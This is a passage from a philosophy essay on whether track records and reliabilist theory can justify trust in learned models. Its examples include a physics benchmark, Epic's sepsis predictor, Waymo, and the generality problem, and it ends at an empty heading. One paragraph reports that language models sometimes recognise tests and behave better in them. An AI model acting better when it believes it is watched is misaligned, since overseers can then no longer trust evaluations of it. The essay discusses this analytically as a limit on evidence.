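A bank that knows how last year's loans turned out will want to use that record to decide how far to believe its model this year. An inference from a system's past successes to its reliability in further cases is a *track-record argument*. It has four premises:

1. The system was right in k of n observed cases.
2. The people who graded those cases graded them correctly.
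3. The observed cases are representative of the cases to come.
4. The system has not changed.

The argument from past success concludes that a system will be right in about the same proportion of future cases as past ones. A loan officer can have justified beliefs about applicants without this argument, but to know that they are justified, she needs evidence that the model is reliable. The most common kind of evidence is a track record. Durán and Formanek count a history of successful use among their reliability indicators.

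We establish the first premise by counting past successes, but even a perfect record is weaker evidence than it sounds. A system with error rate p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of being right n times in a row, and this chance is still 5 percent when p is about 3/n. So fifty straight successes are compatible with an error rate of nearly 6 percent. The count must also cover every case or a random selection of them. If a vendor publishes results only from the hospitals where its product did well, the published success rate will be too high, even if every reported success is real.

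### Errors in the answer key

*TheoPhysEval* (Chandra, Mahajan and colleagues, 2026) collects 50 unpublished research problems in theoretical physics from specialists. A world expert could typically solve one in about a day or less. The researchers asked for numerical answers that are hard to guess, and did not use a language model as the judge because it would add another source of error. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, with access to the web and calculation tools, solved 49 of the 50 correctly at an average cost of under three dollars per problem.

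The first count was lower because the researchers had marked several more of the model's answers wrong. When they consulted the experts who had supplied the problems, they found subtle errors in the experts' own solutions. After the experts corrected these, all of those answers turned out to be right. The one problem the model still missed asks for an equation that would produce a given curve, and its solution involves some play on the wording.

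When a system is more accurate than its graders, its score mostly measures the graders' accuracy. Suppose radiologists supply the reference readings for a set of chest scans and get 5 percent of them wrong. A perfect classifier will score 95 percent, while one that matches every reading, including the wrong ones, will score 100 percent, so a hospital that chose between them by score would buy the less accurate one.

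The corrections in the physics test could only raise the model's score, because answers are checked again when the model and an expert disagree, not when they make the same mistake. Two solvers who err independently seldom arrive at the same wrong number, so shared mistakes are probably rare here. They are still possible, since the model and the expert could rely on the same faulty formula in the literature, and some of the experts had used AI tools to solve their problems. The sample is also small, so even with a perfect answer key, a score of 49 out of 50 is compatible with a success rate as low as 89 percent on problems of this kind.

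Graders can also disagree about what counts as a right answer. Sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, has several official definitions. *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions* (Dutta, McMurry and colleagues, 2026) grades one model under three of them, using the same 198,494 visits to a group of Boston-area hospitals each time. The model is the second version of a sepsis predictor made by Epic, a hospital record software company. Its performance is measured by AUROC, the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with sepsis a higher score than a randomly chosen patient without it. A model that guesses has an AUROC of 0.5. The sepsis model's was 0.94 under the definition used for hospital quality reporting, 0.89 under the definition most common in research, and 0.85 under the one designed for public health surveillance. Under the first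 definition, 2,366 visits counted as sepsis, compared with 5,832 under the second.

Two of these definitions depend partly on what doctors did, such as ordering a culture or giving antibiotics. An alert that prompts a doctor to do these things can help create the record that later counts as a success for the model. Dutta and colleagues avoided this problem by hiding the scores from doctors during the study.

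### Using a source to check itself

In these cases the grades came at least partly from outside the system. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers what happens when no outside source is available. Suppose you look out of the kitchen window and come to believe there is a goldfinch outside. To check whether you are right, I can look for myself or examine a photograph, but at some point I have to use my senses. A track-record argument for the reliability of sense perception therefore takes its premises from sense perception.

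Alston calls this argument *epistemically circular* because a person who accepts its premises is already relying in practice on its conclusion, that perception is reliable. The argument is not circular in the ordinary logical sense, since the conclusion is not among the premises. Alston calls a source of belief *basic* if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to use premises drawn from that source. He thinks perception, memory, introspection and reasoning, including induction, are plausibly basic.

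Alston argues that an epistemically circular argument can still justify its conclusion. It couldn't if a person had to be justified in thinking perception reliable before she could be justified in believing that there is a goldfinch outside. Alston rejects this requirement because it leads to a regress. If an experience can justify a belief only when combined with a justified belief that such experiences are reliable guides, then that combination should also require a further justified belief that it is reliable, and so on. At some point a condition has to justify a belief simply by holding. Once we accept that perceptual beliefs can be justified in this way, a person can use them as premises in an argument that perception is reliable. But she can't use the argument to persuade someone who really doubts this, because he will not accept the premises.

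A pneumonia classifier isn't a basic source, because the new hospital can compare the classifier's labels with laboratory results and patient outcomes. The staff rely on their eyesight to read the laboratory report, but not on the classifier, so they don't need a circular argument to show that it is reliable.

### The gauge that was never checked

Reliabilism seems to allow such an argument anyway. This is the *bootstrapping* objection, which Jonathan Vogel raised in 2000 against reliabilism about knowledge. Briesen, in *Reliabilism, Bootstrapping, and Epistemic Circularity*, sets it out for justification. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge, but she has no reason to think that the gauge is reliable or that it isn't. She looks at it and reasons as follows:

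- The gauge reads "full".
- The tank is full.
- So the gauge's reading matches the contents of the tank.

She does this many times, whatever the reading, without ever checking the tank with a dipstick, and eventually concludes by induction that the gauge is reliable.

The first belief comes from eyesight and the second from believing the gauge, and both processes are reliable. The third follows from the first two, and induction from a long record is reliable too. Roxanne has no defeater at any stage, so reliabilism seems to imply that she is justified in believing that the gauge is reliable, even though she has learned nothing about whether it is.

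Cohen (2010), in *Bootstrapping, Defeasible Reasoning, and A Priori Justification*, shows that the problem affects reliabilism and every other theory on which a source can justify a person's beliefs before she has any justification for thinking the source reliable. On some internalist theories, for instance, a card's looking red is enough to justify believing that it is red. Someone could then "test" her colour vision by looking at a series of cards, noting each time that the card looks red and is red, and concluding that her colour vision works.

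In *Tell Me You Love Me*, Titelbaum explains what is wrong with this using the idea of a "no-lose investigation". The investigator starts with a claim she isn't yet justified in believing. She knows in advance that the investigation will justify her in believing the claim if it is true, and that it will never justify her in believing the claim is false. Titelbaum compares this to the case of a king who wants to know whether his jester is a ladies' man. The king orders the jester to describe his conquests, truthfully if he has had any and with convincing inventions if he hasn't. The tales happen to be true, but the king should not be able to gain justification by ordering favourable evidence.

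The doctor at the new hospital could do the same thing with the classifier. She reads "pneumonia", believes that the patient has pneumonia, and records the label as correct. After a thousand scans she has recorded a thousand successes, as she would have with a classifier that labelled scans at random.

### Replies for the reliabilist

One reply is that Roxanne's belief about the gauge is justified, but Cohen thinks this is untenable. The person with the coloured cards knows before she starts that every card will count as a "success", so the test can't confirm that her vision is reliable. She might learn a little if the colours stayed steady as she looked, but they could be just as steady for someone to whom red things always look green.

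The better reply is that bootstrapping is an unreliable process. A person who uses it will conclude that a gauge is reliable whether or not it is. Hilary Kornblith defends a version of this reply in which the relevant process is the whole sequence, from looking at the gauge to concluding that it is accurate. Briesen agrees that reliabilists should call bootstrapping unreliable, and argues that they can, without circular reasoning, answer a sceptic who denies that we have justified beliefs about the world. They would need circular reasoning to answer a sceptic who denies that we are justified in believing that those beliefs are justified, but Briesen thinks they can accept having no answer to that sceptic.

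Weatherson (2012), in *The Temporal Generality Problem*, accepts Kornblith's description of the process but finds a difficulty in it. Roxanne's belief that the gauge is accurate today comes at the end of both a long unreliable process and a short reliable one, in which she deduces an obvious consequence from two justified beliefs. If a belief is justified whenever a reliable process produced it and unjustified whenever an unreliable one did, her belief is both justified and unjustified. Reliabilists therefore have to say which process counts, and why.

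Jonathan Weisberg has proposed a rule that would identify the fault. Put simply, a person can't use an intermediate conclusion to support a further one that her original premises don't support. A card's looking red doesn't support the claim that colour vision is reliable, so she can't reach that claim through the belief that the card is red. Cohen objects that the rule blocks too much, because it would let someone believe that a card looks red and is red, but not that its apparent colour matches its real colour. *Proper bootstrapping* (2013) also finds Weisberg's rule too sweeping and argues that more modest restrictions are enough to answer the objection to reliabilism.

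All of these repairs have problems, but Kornblith's description seems right. If a procedure gives the same verdict for every gauge, its verdict about this one is no evidence of reliability, even when the verdict is true. Under this repair, Roxanne can still be justified in believing that the tank is full, just as the doctor can be justified in believing that her patient has pneumonia. They lack justification only for the further belief that the instrument is reliable.

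### Models that grade models

Developers often use language models to grade the answers of other language models, because human grading is slow and expensive. A model that grades its own answers is in a slightly better position than Roxanne, because it may mark some of them wrong on a second pass, so the test can have a bad result. But if the model gives the same wrong answer both times, the error counts as a success.

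A second model helps to the extent that its errors are independent of the first model's. Suppose two models each answer 80 percent of a set of open-ended questions correctly. If their errors are independent and two wrong answers almost never match, the models agree on about 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 percent of the questions. Someone who knows only the agreement rate and assumes the models are equally accurate can take its square root to recover the 80 percent.

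Now suppose the models learned from much the same text and give the same wrong answer to 15 percent of the questions. Both are right on 75 percent, and each is right alone on another 5 percent, so each is still 80 percent accurate. But they agree on 90 percent of the questions, so the same calculation gives an accuracy of 95 percent. This overestimate grows as the models become more alike.

A reliabilist can treat the grading model as another instrument, whose verdicts justify beliefs if they are true often enough. People can test this by checking a sample of the grades by an independent method. Independence also matters when people do the grading. If radiologists at the new hospital see the classifier's label before deciding on the correct reading, some of them will be swayed by it, and the classifier's record will look better than it should.

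### The Epic sepsis model

Epic's sepsis model shows how badly the third premise, that the observed cases are representative, can fail. Epic released the first version in 2018, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Researchers at the University of Michigan then tested it on nearly 40,000 hospitalisations there from 2018 and 2019. Becker's Hospital Review's *Epic’s widely used sepsis prediction model performs worse than claimed, research finds* gives the 2021 result as 63 percent on a measure of how well the model ranked patients by risk, compared with 76 to 83 percent on Epic's fact sheet. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* cites earlier research in which the model caught only 33 percent of sepsis cases at the standard alert settings and 12 percent of its alerts were correct.

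Later research confirmed the gap. *A Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support* pooled three studies covering 922,754 cases and found an AUROC of 0.65. The results varied greatly from place to place. *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors*, from IHPI, a health policy institute at the University of Michigan, reports that the model did worse in centres with more sepsis, more cancer patients and more patients with several illnesses, which are presumably among the hospitals that most want a warning.

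A change of patients does not explain the whole gap. According to Michigan Medicine's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, one of the researchers accepted that Epic's own analysis was not wrong. He said that Epic defined sepsis by billing codes, which his team considered imprecise, so part of the disagreement was about how to define sepsis. The gap was also smaller for another Epic model, which predicts unplanned readmissions. The same meta-analysis found a pooled AUROC of 0.70 for that model, compared with the 0.73 that Epic had reported from one site.

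Epic released a second version of the sepsis model in 2022, with a different design that could be adjusted to each hospital's past patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues tested it on 227,091 encounters in four American health systems, each of which had adjusted the model to its own data (*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, 2026). The table compares the four health systems, each at the alert threshold that catches 60 percent of its sepsis cases.

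| Health system | AUROC | Score needed for an alert | Share of flagged encounters with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 0.82 | 14 | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 0.85 | 29 | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 0.90 | 37 | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 0.92 | 35 | 20% |

The new version did better than the old one at every site, and its AUROC was similar to or higher than what Epic had found in its own tests. But the same score means different things at different sites. A score of 20, for example, would trigger an alert only at Michigan. At every site, most of the flagged patients did not have sepsis, so a doctor who concluded from an alert alone that "this patient is developing sepsis" would usually be wrong. She would do better to believe that the patient's risk is raised.

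The figures also leave out patients who met the criteria for sepsis within the first hour, before a blood count was available. These patients, whom the researchers excluded on Epic's advice, made up 10 to 30 percent of the sepsis cases, depending on the site. Doctors could also see the alerts during the study, which might have affected who counted as a sepsis case, although the rate of sepsis at each site stayed close to its historical level.

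Performance can also vary within one health system. In the Boston data, Dutta and colleagues found that the model's AUROC for predicting sepsis within the next eight hours was 0.90 in emergency departments, 0.82 on ordinary wards and 0.76 in intensive care.

### Memorised questions and recognised tests

Developers train language models on enormous amounts of text, which may include the questions and answers from tests the models are later given. A model can then score well by reproducing answers it could not have worked out. This problem, called *benchmark contamination*, makes the observed cases unrepresentative because they are easier than new ones, and it is hard to detect from the score.

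OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 100 percent on ExploitBench, a cybersecurity test. noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a post on a company blog, says that the score falls to 39 percent on a version of the test rebuilt without software flaws that were already public. The fall could be due to contamination, meaning that the model was trained on material from the original test, but the new tasks may also be harder. The two scores alone aren't enough to separate these explanations.

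Chandra and colleagues used unpublished problems to avoid contamination, though they could not rule out that some solutions had leaked when experts used AI tools. GPT-6 Astra still solved 46 of the 50 problems without web access, which the researchers take as a sign that it has memorised much of the physics literature. Memorising the literature doesn't weaken the track-record argument, because the model will still have that knowledge in later cases, but memorising answers to the test problems would, because those answers wouldn't help it solve new ones.

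The physics problems were not a random sample of a physicist's work either. The organisers invited experts they knew and needed problems with definite, checkable answers. The researchers point out that most of the work in research comes before there is such a problem to solve, in choosing a question and turning it into a calculation. The score is strong evidence about well-defined calculations but much weaker evidence about the rest of a physicist's work.

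Language models can also often tell a test from ordinary use, as researchers reported repeatedly in 2025 and 2026. Some models mention in their written reasoning that a situation looks like a test, and some behave better when they do. If good behaviour depends on the signs of a test, a long record of good behaviour in tests is poor evidence of how a model will behave in ordinary use, however carefully people graded it. A model can recognise a test only if it differs from ordinary use in some way, such as an artificial scenario or unusually neat instructions. This problem would not arise if evaluators graded a random sample of the model's real work afterwards.

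### A long record and a rare situation

Waymo's driverless cars have one of the largest track records of any learned system. In November 2026, *Fortune* reported a company analysis of more than 270 million driverless miles up to the end of June, which found that the cars were involved in 82 percent fewer injury crashes than comparable human drivers. The cars drove these miles on real roads, so the evidence does not depend on an artificial test.

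On November 11, California barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways after several entered a construction closure and one tried to get around highway patrol cars that were holding back traffic. Waymo said no collisions or injuries resulted, and it paused its driverless freeway rides across the country. Its cars continued to give more than half a million rides a week on city streets.

The closure is consistent with the safety record, because an average over 270 million miles depends almost entirely on common conditions. Freeway closures make up so little of the total that a fleet could handle every one of them badly without much effect on the average. The record also counts only injury crashes, so it leaves out a car that drives into a closed road and hurts nobody. It therefore gives a passenger excellent evidence that she will probably arrive unhurt, but little reason to believe that the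 car will respond correctly to a police roadblock.

Several cars made the same mistake. Human drivers who meet an unfamiliar closure will make different decisions, and most will probably stop. Cars that run the same software are likely to make the same mistake in the same situation, so a million miles driven by a thousand such cars provide less varied evidence than a million miles driven by a thousand people.

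### When the system changes

The fourth premise is that the system still has the parts that produced its record. The first sepsis model was a form of logistic regression, which adds up weighted risk factors, while the second combines many decision trees. The first model's poor record was therefore a bad guide to the second's reliability. In August 2025, more than 100 organisations were still using the first version, and good results for its successor gave them no reason to trust the version they had.

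Local adjustment makes the premise harder to apply, because each hospital ends up with a slightly different model. The four health systems in the table tested four variants, and a fifth hospital would use its own. Freezing the model removes this problem for a single site. Dutta and colleagues kept their model unchanged for more than five months and found no decline in its performance. People who use a language model over the internet often can't freeze it, because the provider can replace it at any time. Whether an updated model is still the same belief-forming process depends on how reliabilists sort processes into types.

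### Hume's problem and shortcut learning

A defender of the classifier could object that these requirements are too strict. David Hume argued in the eighteenth century that every inference from observed cases to unobserved ones assumes that the two are alike, and that we can't use experience to support this assumption without already relying on it. The defender could argue that if we may still believe bread will nourish us tomorrow because it did so yesterday, the doctor may believe the classifier will work at her hospital because it worked at another.

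This reply is right that nobody can prove that future cases will resemble past ones, and that it would be unfair to demand such a proof only for machine learning. An argument that induction is reliable because it has worked before itself uses induction, which is why Alston lists induction among the basic sources. Reliabilists can accept this because, on their view, people can get justified beliefs by induction if it is in fact reliable, whether or not they can answer Hume.

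But the doctor has a specific reason for doubt, which Hume didn't have about tomorrow's bread. She knows that a change of hospital has spoiled the performance of similar models, and, as the two-worlds argument showed, she can't tell from unlabelled scans whether it has done so here.

*Shortcut learning* makes the problem worse. The Covid detector that used the space above patients' shoulders had learned a shortcut, a feature that correlates with the right answer in the training data but has no stable connection with it. Suppose the test hospital uses a portable scanner for patients who are too ill to walk, and most of these patients have pneumonia. One classifier responds to haze in the lungs and another to the look of a portable scan. Both may be right about the same 90 percent of patients at the test hospital, in which case their records will be identical. At a hospital that uses portable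 scanners for everyone, the second classifier will label every patient "pneumonia", so if one patient in ten has the disease, it will be right 10 percent of the time.

Adding more scans from the test hospital would not distinguish between the two classifiers, because the shortcut works there. Real models have many opportunities to learn such shortcuts. Zech and colleagues found that their networks could tell almost perfectly which hospital system a chest scan came from. The first Epic sepsis model used antibiotic orders as a predictor, which Wong and colleagues list among the possible reasons for its poor performance. A doctor who orders antibiotics usually suspects an infection already, so a model can seem to predict sepsis by detecting the doctor's suspicion.

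People learn shortcuts too. A doctor who trained at one hospital may have picked up habits that fail at the next, and nobody can follow the steps in her brain either. We also sometimes trust a medicine before anyone can explain how it works. But in these cases we know more about which changes matter. We have good biological reasons to expect a medicine to act in much the same way in two neighbouring towns, and we know roughly which patients might be exceptions. An opaque classifier may be strongly affected by a change that no radiologist would notice and unaffected by one that looks serious. The premise that the new cases are similar *in the relevant respects* is hard to support when nobody knows which respects are relevant.

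Evidence from many different places can partly make up for this. If a classifier has stayed accurate through many changes of scanner and population, that is a reason to expect it to stay accurate through another, even if nobody knows why. But the sample size is then the number of hospitals, and the number of patients matters much less. Wong and colleagues had 227,091 encounters but only four health systems. If those four and a fifth were drawn at random from the same larger group, each of the five would be equally likely to have the lowest AUROC. There would therefore be a one-in-five chance that the model did worse at the fifth than at any of the other four, and another 200,000 patients from the original four would not change that.

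## The generality problem for learned models

Only a kind of process can have a success rate, and a single reading by the classifier belongs to many kinds at once. Suppose a doctor at the new hospital uses the classifier on a patient in intensive care, and that a belief is justified only if the process behind it is right at least 90 percent of the time. Suppose also that many other hospitals use the classifier, nearly all with the same mix of patients as the test hospital, and that it does unusually well on younger patients. Her belief then belongs to all of these types:

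| Type of process | Share of true beliefs | At least 0.9? |
|---|---|---|
| Believing the classifier at any hospital | 0.944 | Yes |
| Believing the classifier at the new hospital | 0.854 | No |
| Believing the classifier about a patient in intensive care | 0.80 | No |
| Believing the classifier about an intensive-care patient under 40 | 0.93 | Yes |
| Believing the classifier about this particular scan | 1 or 0 | Only if the label is right |

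The doctor formed one belief, once and in one way, but whether it is justified depends on which row we use. Reliabilism as stated so far does not specify the row. The *generality problem* is the problem of saying which of the many types a process token belongs to determines its reliability. Goldman saw the difficulty in 1979, and Richard Feldman named it in 1985.

The problem disappears when all the plausible types lead to the same verdict. If the doctor needed only 75 percent reliability, the first four rows would all lead to the same verdict, and she could ignore the differences between them.

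### What a solution has to do

Conee and Feldman (1998), in *The Generality Problem for Reliabilism*, describe Smith, who looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon and sees a maple tree. Her belief that there is a maple outside is plainly justified. It comes from vision, which is fairly reliable, and from recognising maple leaves, which is more reliable still. It also comes from classifying a tree behind a solid obstruction, which is usually very unreliable but works here because the obstruction is a pane of glass.

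They set three requirements for a solution. One is that it must be principled, meaning that a general rule picks the type, instead of the philosopher choosing a convenient one for each case. They compare choosing for convenience to claiming that "the suitable type" of horse wins races, then deciding which type was suitable after seeing which horse won. A vendor who quotes 0.944 and a critic who quotes 0.80 may both be choosing a type this way.

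The rule must also give defensible verdicts about which beliefs are justified, though it may be vague where justification itself is vague. Finally, it must stay true to reliabilism. Someone could sort all processes into "believing on adequate evidence" and "believing on inadequate evidence" and get sensible verdicts, but a theory of evidence would then explain those verdicts instead of reliability.

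Everyday categories of belief-forming process are too broad to determine whether a belief is justified. A hasty glance is enough to justify believing that there is a tree in the garden, but not that it has exactly 4,000 leaves. "Using diagnostic software" is too broad in the same way. Types can also be too narrow. A type that covers only one belief is perfectly reliable if that belief is true and perfectly unreliable if it is false.

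### Typing by evidence

In Juan Comesaña's 2006 solution, as Lyons summarises it in *Algorithm and Parameters*, the relevant process type for a belief that p based on evidence e is believing that p on the basis of e. The doctor's process type is therefore believing that a patient has pneumonia on the basis of the screen showing "pneumonia".

The reliability of this type depends on which label the classifier gives, so it can differ from the classifier's overall accuracy. Suppose 200 of every 1,000 patients scanned at the new hospital have pneumonia. The classifier detects 160 of them and wrongly flags 106 of the other 800, so it is right 854 times, or about 85 percent of the time. But only 160 of its 266 "pneumonia" labels are correct, or 60 percent, compared with 694 of its 734 "no pneumonia" labels, or about 95 percent. On Comesaña's rule, a doctor who needs 90 percent reliability is justified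 in believing the negative readings but not the positive ones. That seems better than using a single figure for both.

Under this rule, if the doctor bases her belief only on the word on the screen, her belief about an intensive-care patient has the same type as her belief about a patient on a ward. If she also considers the patient's condition, the type changes. This is a natural result for a theory about beliefs, but it means that two doctors who read the same output can have beliefs of different types.

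The rule has more trouble with mathematics. Suppose a chatbot answers questions about prime numbers by guessing, and a user believes that 7,919 is prime because the chatbot answered "prime". Since 7,919 is necessarily prime, the process of believing *that 7,919 is prime* on this basis can never produce a false belief, so it is perfectly reliable, however bad the chatbot is. Conee and Feldman raise this objection against any rule on which every belief in a type has the same content. A defender could widen the type to include the chatbot's answers about other numbers, but she would then have to say which other numbers, and so would face the generality problem again.

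### The narrowest type

In 1986 Goldman suggested using the narrowest process type that is causally operative in producing the belief. This excludes irrelevant facts such as the day of the week, but it can make the type too narrow to reflect how someone reasoned. Conee and Feldman imagine Jones, who believes that nine is the magic number for elms. He counts the notches on a leaf, divides by six, gets nine and concludes that the tree is an elm. If only elm leaves have that exact look, the narrowest type that covers his belief never leads to error, so on Goldman's proposal Jones is as well justified as a botanist who recognises the leaf.

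The consequences are worse for a fixed classifier, which returns the same label whenever it receives the same image file. The narrowest process type therefore covers one file and one label, and that label is either always right or always wrong.

### Beebe's rule and its collapse

James Beebe (2004) tried to find a principled stopping place between the broad types and the narrow ones. His rule has two steps. All the tokens of a type must solve the same information-processing problem, by the same algorithm, in systems with the same cognitive architecture, meaning the same set of basic cognitive capacities. Among the types that pass this test, the relevant one is the broadest that is *statistically homogeneous*. A type T is homogeneous if no further factor F changes its rate of success, that is, if there is no F for which

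P(true belief | T and F) ≠ P(true belief | T).

Beebe's rule looks well suited to the classifier. The classifier's readings all solve the same problem by the same algorithm, so they all pass the first test. They are not homogeneous, because the classifier is right more often about ward patients than about those in intensive care. The rule therefore separates the two groups, as a careful hospital would. Accuracy also varies with age, so the rule separates younger patients from older ones. It presumably doesn't vary with the day of the week, so the rule ignores the day.

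Dutant and Olsson (2013) proved in *Is There a Statistical Solution to the Generality Problem?* that the dividing goes too far. In an example from Lyons, someone "multiplies" two numbers by adding them. Of the 100 ordered pairs of whole numbers from 1 to 10, he gets only 2 × 2 right, so his success rate is 1 percent. The rate rises to 1 in 25 if both numbers are at most 5, 1 in 9 if both are at most 3, and 1 in 4 if both are at most 2. Each restriction changes the rate, so none of these types is homogeneous. The dividing stops only when 2 × 2 is alone in a type with a success rate of 100 percent and the other 99 problems are in a type with a rate of zero. His belief that 2 × 2 = 4 then counts as justified, although he does not know how to multiply.

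Every homogeneous type must have a success rate of exactly 1 or 0. Suppose a type T has a success rate strictly between 0 and 1, and let T⁺ be the tokens of T that produced true beliefs. T⁺ passes Beebe's first test, since its members all belong to T and so share a problem, an algorithm and an architecture. But its success rate is 1, which differs from the rate of T, so T is not homogeneous. Any type the rule selects for a true belief is therefore perfectly reliable, and any type it selects for a false belief is perfectly unreliable. A true belief that came from wishful thinking would be justified, and no false belief would be.

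One of several repairs Dutant and Olsson consider is to count only factors that move the success rate across the required level, here 0.9. But any type that contains both true and false beliefs still has to be divided. If its rate is below 0.9, separating out the true beliefs raises their rate to 1. If its rate is 0.9 or higher, separating out the false beliefs lowers their rate to 0. The collapse then follows as before.

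Another repair is to ignore small differences in the rate, but this doesn't help unless "small" includes differences of nearly 0.5. A true belief taken alone has a rate of 1, and a false belief has a rate of 0. If a type's rate is 0.5 or less, its true beliefs therefore differ from it by at least 0.5, and if the rate is higher, its false beliefs differ from it by more than 0.5.

A more promising repair comes from the philosopher Wesley Salmon, whose work on probability Beebe drew on. Salmon ruled out divisions that can be made only by referring to the outcome in question, so "the readings that were true" would not be an acceptable type. This blocks the proof, but other factors can cause nearly the same problem. A worthless program might label every scan "pneumonia". Its labels would almost always be right for patients whose still unexamined blood samples contain the bacteria causing pneumonia.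 We can describe a patient's blood without mentioning whether the label is true, so this division seems acceptable. But a doctor's belief in the program's label would then be justified whenever the patient had such a sample.

Dutant and Olsson give a similar example with trees. I think they are right that the repaired rule fails because it measures how likely this belief was to be true in its exact circumstances, and that probability can be high even when the method was terrible.

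They also consider allowing only natural kinds, the categories that appear in scientific laws. This would exclude most of the contrived types. But different sciences use different categories, and a chest scan falls under those of radiology, microbiology and the physics of imaging. Someone would still have to choose which science's to use.

### Algorithm and parameters

Lyons avoids the collapse by leaving success out of the rule. On his view, two process tokens are of the same type if they have the same complete algorithmic description and the same parameter values. An algorithm here is a procedure for getting from inputs to outputs. For example, looking up the answer in a memorised table, repeated addition, and the column method taught in school are three different algorithms for multiplication.

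A parameter is a psychological variable that systematically affects processing, as described by psychological laws. Examples are attention, mood and contrast in the retinal image. Parameters are needed because someone who is drunk may reason by the same algorithm as when sober, but less reliably. The day of the week is not a parameter, and neither is the truth of the resulting belief, since it doesn't affect how the person reaches it. True beliefs therefore can't be separated from false ones merely because they are true.

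A person who multiplies by adding uses the same algorithm on 2 × 2 as on 7 × 8, so his belief that 2 × 2 = 4 is unjustified. Lyons also accepts a less comfortable result about a birdwatcher who identifies all birds by one algorithm and, without knowing it, is much better with some species than with others. If no parameter differs between the species, her beliefs about all of them are equally justified.

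The classifier is much like the birdwatcher, because it performs the same calculation, with the same learned numbers, on every scan. If the relevant process lies wholly in the doctor's head, it is also the same for every patient, because she reads a word and believes it. Either way, her beliefs about ward patients and intensive-care patients are of the same type. Lyons treats the choice of environment as a separate question, but if we judge reliability at the new hospital, it is 0.854. Neither kind of belief is then justified at the 0.9 level, even though the classifier is correct for 98 percent of ward patients.

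This verdict seems too harsh for the ward scans. Adding gives the right answer to 2 × 2 by coincidence, whereas the classifier may do well on ward scans because its developers trained it on thousands of them. Lyons partly answers this objection by arguing that lasting differences in reliability often reflect differences in parameters. A birdwatcher might use seven features to identify blue jays and only two to identify crows, so her beliefs about blue jays would come from a different and better process. A network could likewise have learned many useful features for ward scans and few for intensive care scans.

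Whether it has done so is an empirical question that nobody at the hospital can answer. Lyons's rule relies on psychology to supply the laws, and there is no comparable science of this network. Engineers could borrow his test, though, which counts recognising dogs and recognising cats as one algorithm if brain damage could not remove the first ability without the second. They can switch off parts of a network and see whether it loses its accuracy on intensive-care scans but keeps it on ward scans. I expect most parts to contribute to both, to differing degrees, so the test would not draw a sharp line.

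Another option is to keep the broad type but restrict the cases over which its reliability is calculated.

### The types people use

Most of these rules would surprise the people whose beliefs they classify. *The Generality Problem Naturalized* (Olsson, 2011) instead starts from how people already sort processes. Olsson argues that reliabilism is meant to clarify the concept of justification, not to provide a procedure for deciding in practice who is justified. A clarified concept has to fit most of the clear cases. For example, if we see Wilma standing in front of a tree in daylight, we all agree she is justified in believing there is a tree there. Olsson thinks this is a problem for reliabilism only if we disagree about whether her process was reliable, which experiments can test.

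Psychologists have found that people asked to name an object tend to choose a middle level of generality. They usually call a spaniel a dog, for example, rather than an animal or a spaniel. Jönsson's *A Reliabilism Built on Cognitive Convergence* (2013) reports three experiments on belief-forming processes. In two of them, people named processes freely, and the results support a similar "basic level" for these processes. According to Lyons, the names are very coarse, such as seeing, hearing, remembering and having a hunch.

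Coarse names are a problem when people use machine learning. A colleague explaining how the doctor came to believe that her patient has pneumonia would probably say that "the computer flagged it" or "the AI picked it up", and could say the same if the program had guessed. If the relevant type is "believing what the AI says", its success rate is an average over radiology software, chatbots and everything else people call AI, so we can learn almost nothing about this belief from it. People could learn finer names, but they are likely to take them from products, and different versions of a model often share a product name. The same model can also be sold under several names.

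Olsson later allowed for narrower categories. On his revised rule, the relevant type is the broadest category that has the same status, reliable or unreliable, as the narrowest category to which the token belongs. Lyons objects that the rule doesn't limit how narrow a category can be. If the narrowest category contains only the one belief, the relevant type is again reliable exactly when that belief is true.

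On Mark Heller's earlier proposal, the context of the conversation determines the type. This fits some talk about models fairly well. A manager deciding whether to buy the classifier wants to know how well it performs across the whole hospital, while a consultant in intensive care wants to know how well it performs on her patients. One could call it reliable and the other unreliable without either being wrong. But when someone says that the doctor knows her patient has pneumonia, nobody may have a type in mind. The speaker may also have the wrong process in mind. In an example from Conee and Feldman, Jones thinks Smith identified a bird from a bad glimpse, when in fact she recognised its song. Whether Smith's belief is justified depends on how she identified the bird, regardless of what Jones thinks.

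The choice of level matters when people compare a model with a doctor. Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, points out that one may be more reliable than the other across the whole population but less reliable in the local community, or for patients with a particular disease. There may be no obvious reason to prefer one of these comparisons over the others.

### Is it everybody's problem?

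Conee and Feldman concluded that process reliabilism looked "hopeless" without a brand new idea. Nearly thirty years later, Beddor (2026), in *Reliabilism and its Rivals*, still counts it among the leading theories of justification. This may be partly because many reliabilists think their critics face the generality problem too.

Comesaña argues that every theory of justification must explain what basing a belief on evidence is. Conee and Feldman are *evidentialists*, who hold that a belief is justified when it fits the believer's evidence. But a person can have excellent evidence for a belief and yet hold it out of spite, so evidentialists also need an account of basing. If evidentialists are entitled to such an account, reliabilists may use it to pick out process types. Michael Bishop similarly argues that every theory must make sense of the inference "I formed this belief by a reliable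 process, so it is probably true".

The reply has some force in the doctor's case. Suppose she knows all the figures in the table and asks how strongly the label "pneumonia" supports her belief. An evidentialist must tell her which figure to use, and the reliabilist faced a similar question. Statisticians call this the reference class problem.

The two positions differ somewhat, though. An evidentialist can advise the doctor to use everything she knows about the patient, and so to prefer the figure for intensive care to the figure for the whole hospital. Her information limits how finely she can divide the cases. A reliabilist can't rely on that limit, because on his view the belief has a definite reliability even if the doctor knows none of the figures. Showing that a problem is widely shared also doesn't tell us how to classify a single process, a complaint Dutant and Olsson make about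 several replies.

Baker-Hytch (2018) argues in *Complexly Based Beliefs and the Generality Problem for Reliabilism* that no process type gives the right verdict on beliefs inferred from many different pieces of evidence, which he thinks is a worse problem than having too many types to choose from. His example is a historian who infers from chronicles, coins and a pamphlet that an ancient king freed a group of slaves. Many doctors reason similarly when they use models, weighing the output against blood tests, the patient's history and their own reading of the scan. If Baker-Hytch is right, even a perfect rule for typing the classifier's outputs would not provide a suitable type for those doctors' beliefs.

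### What is different about learned models

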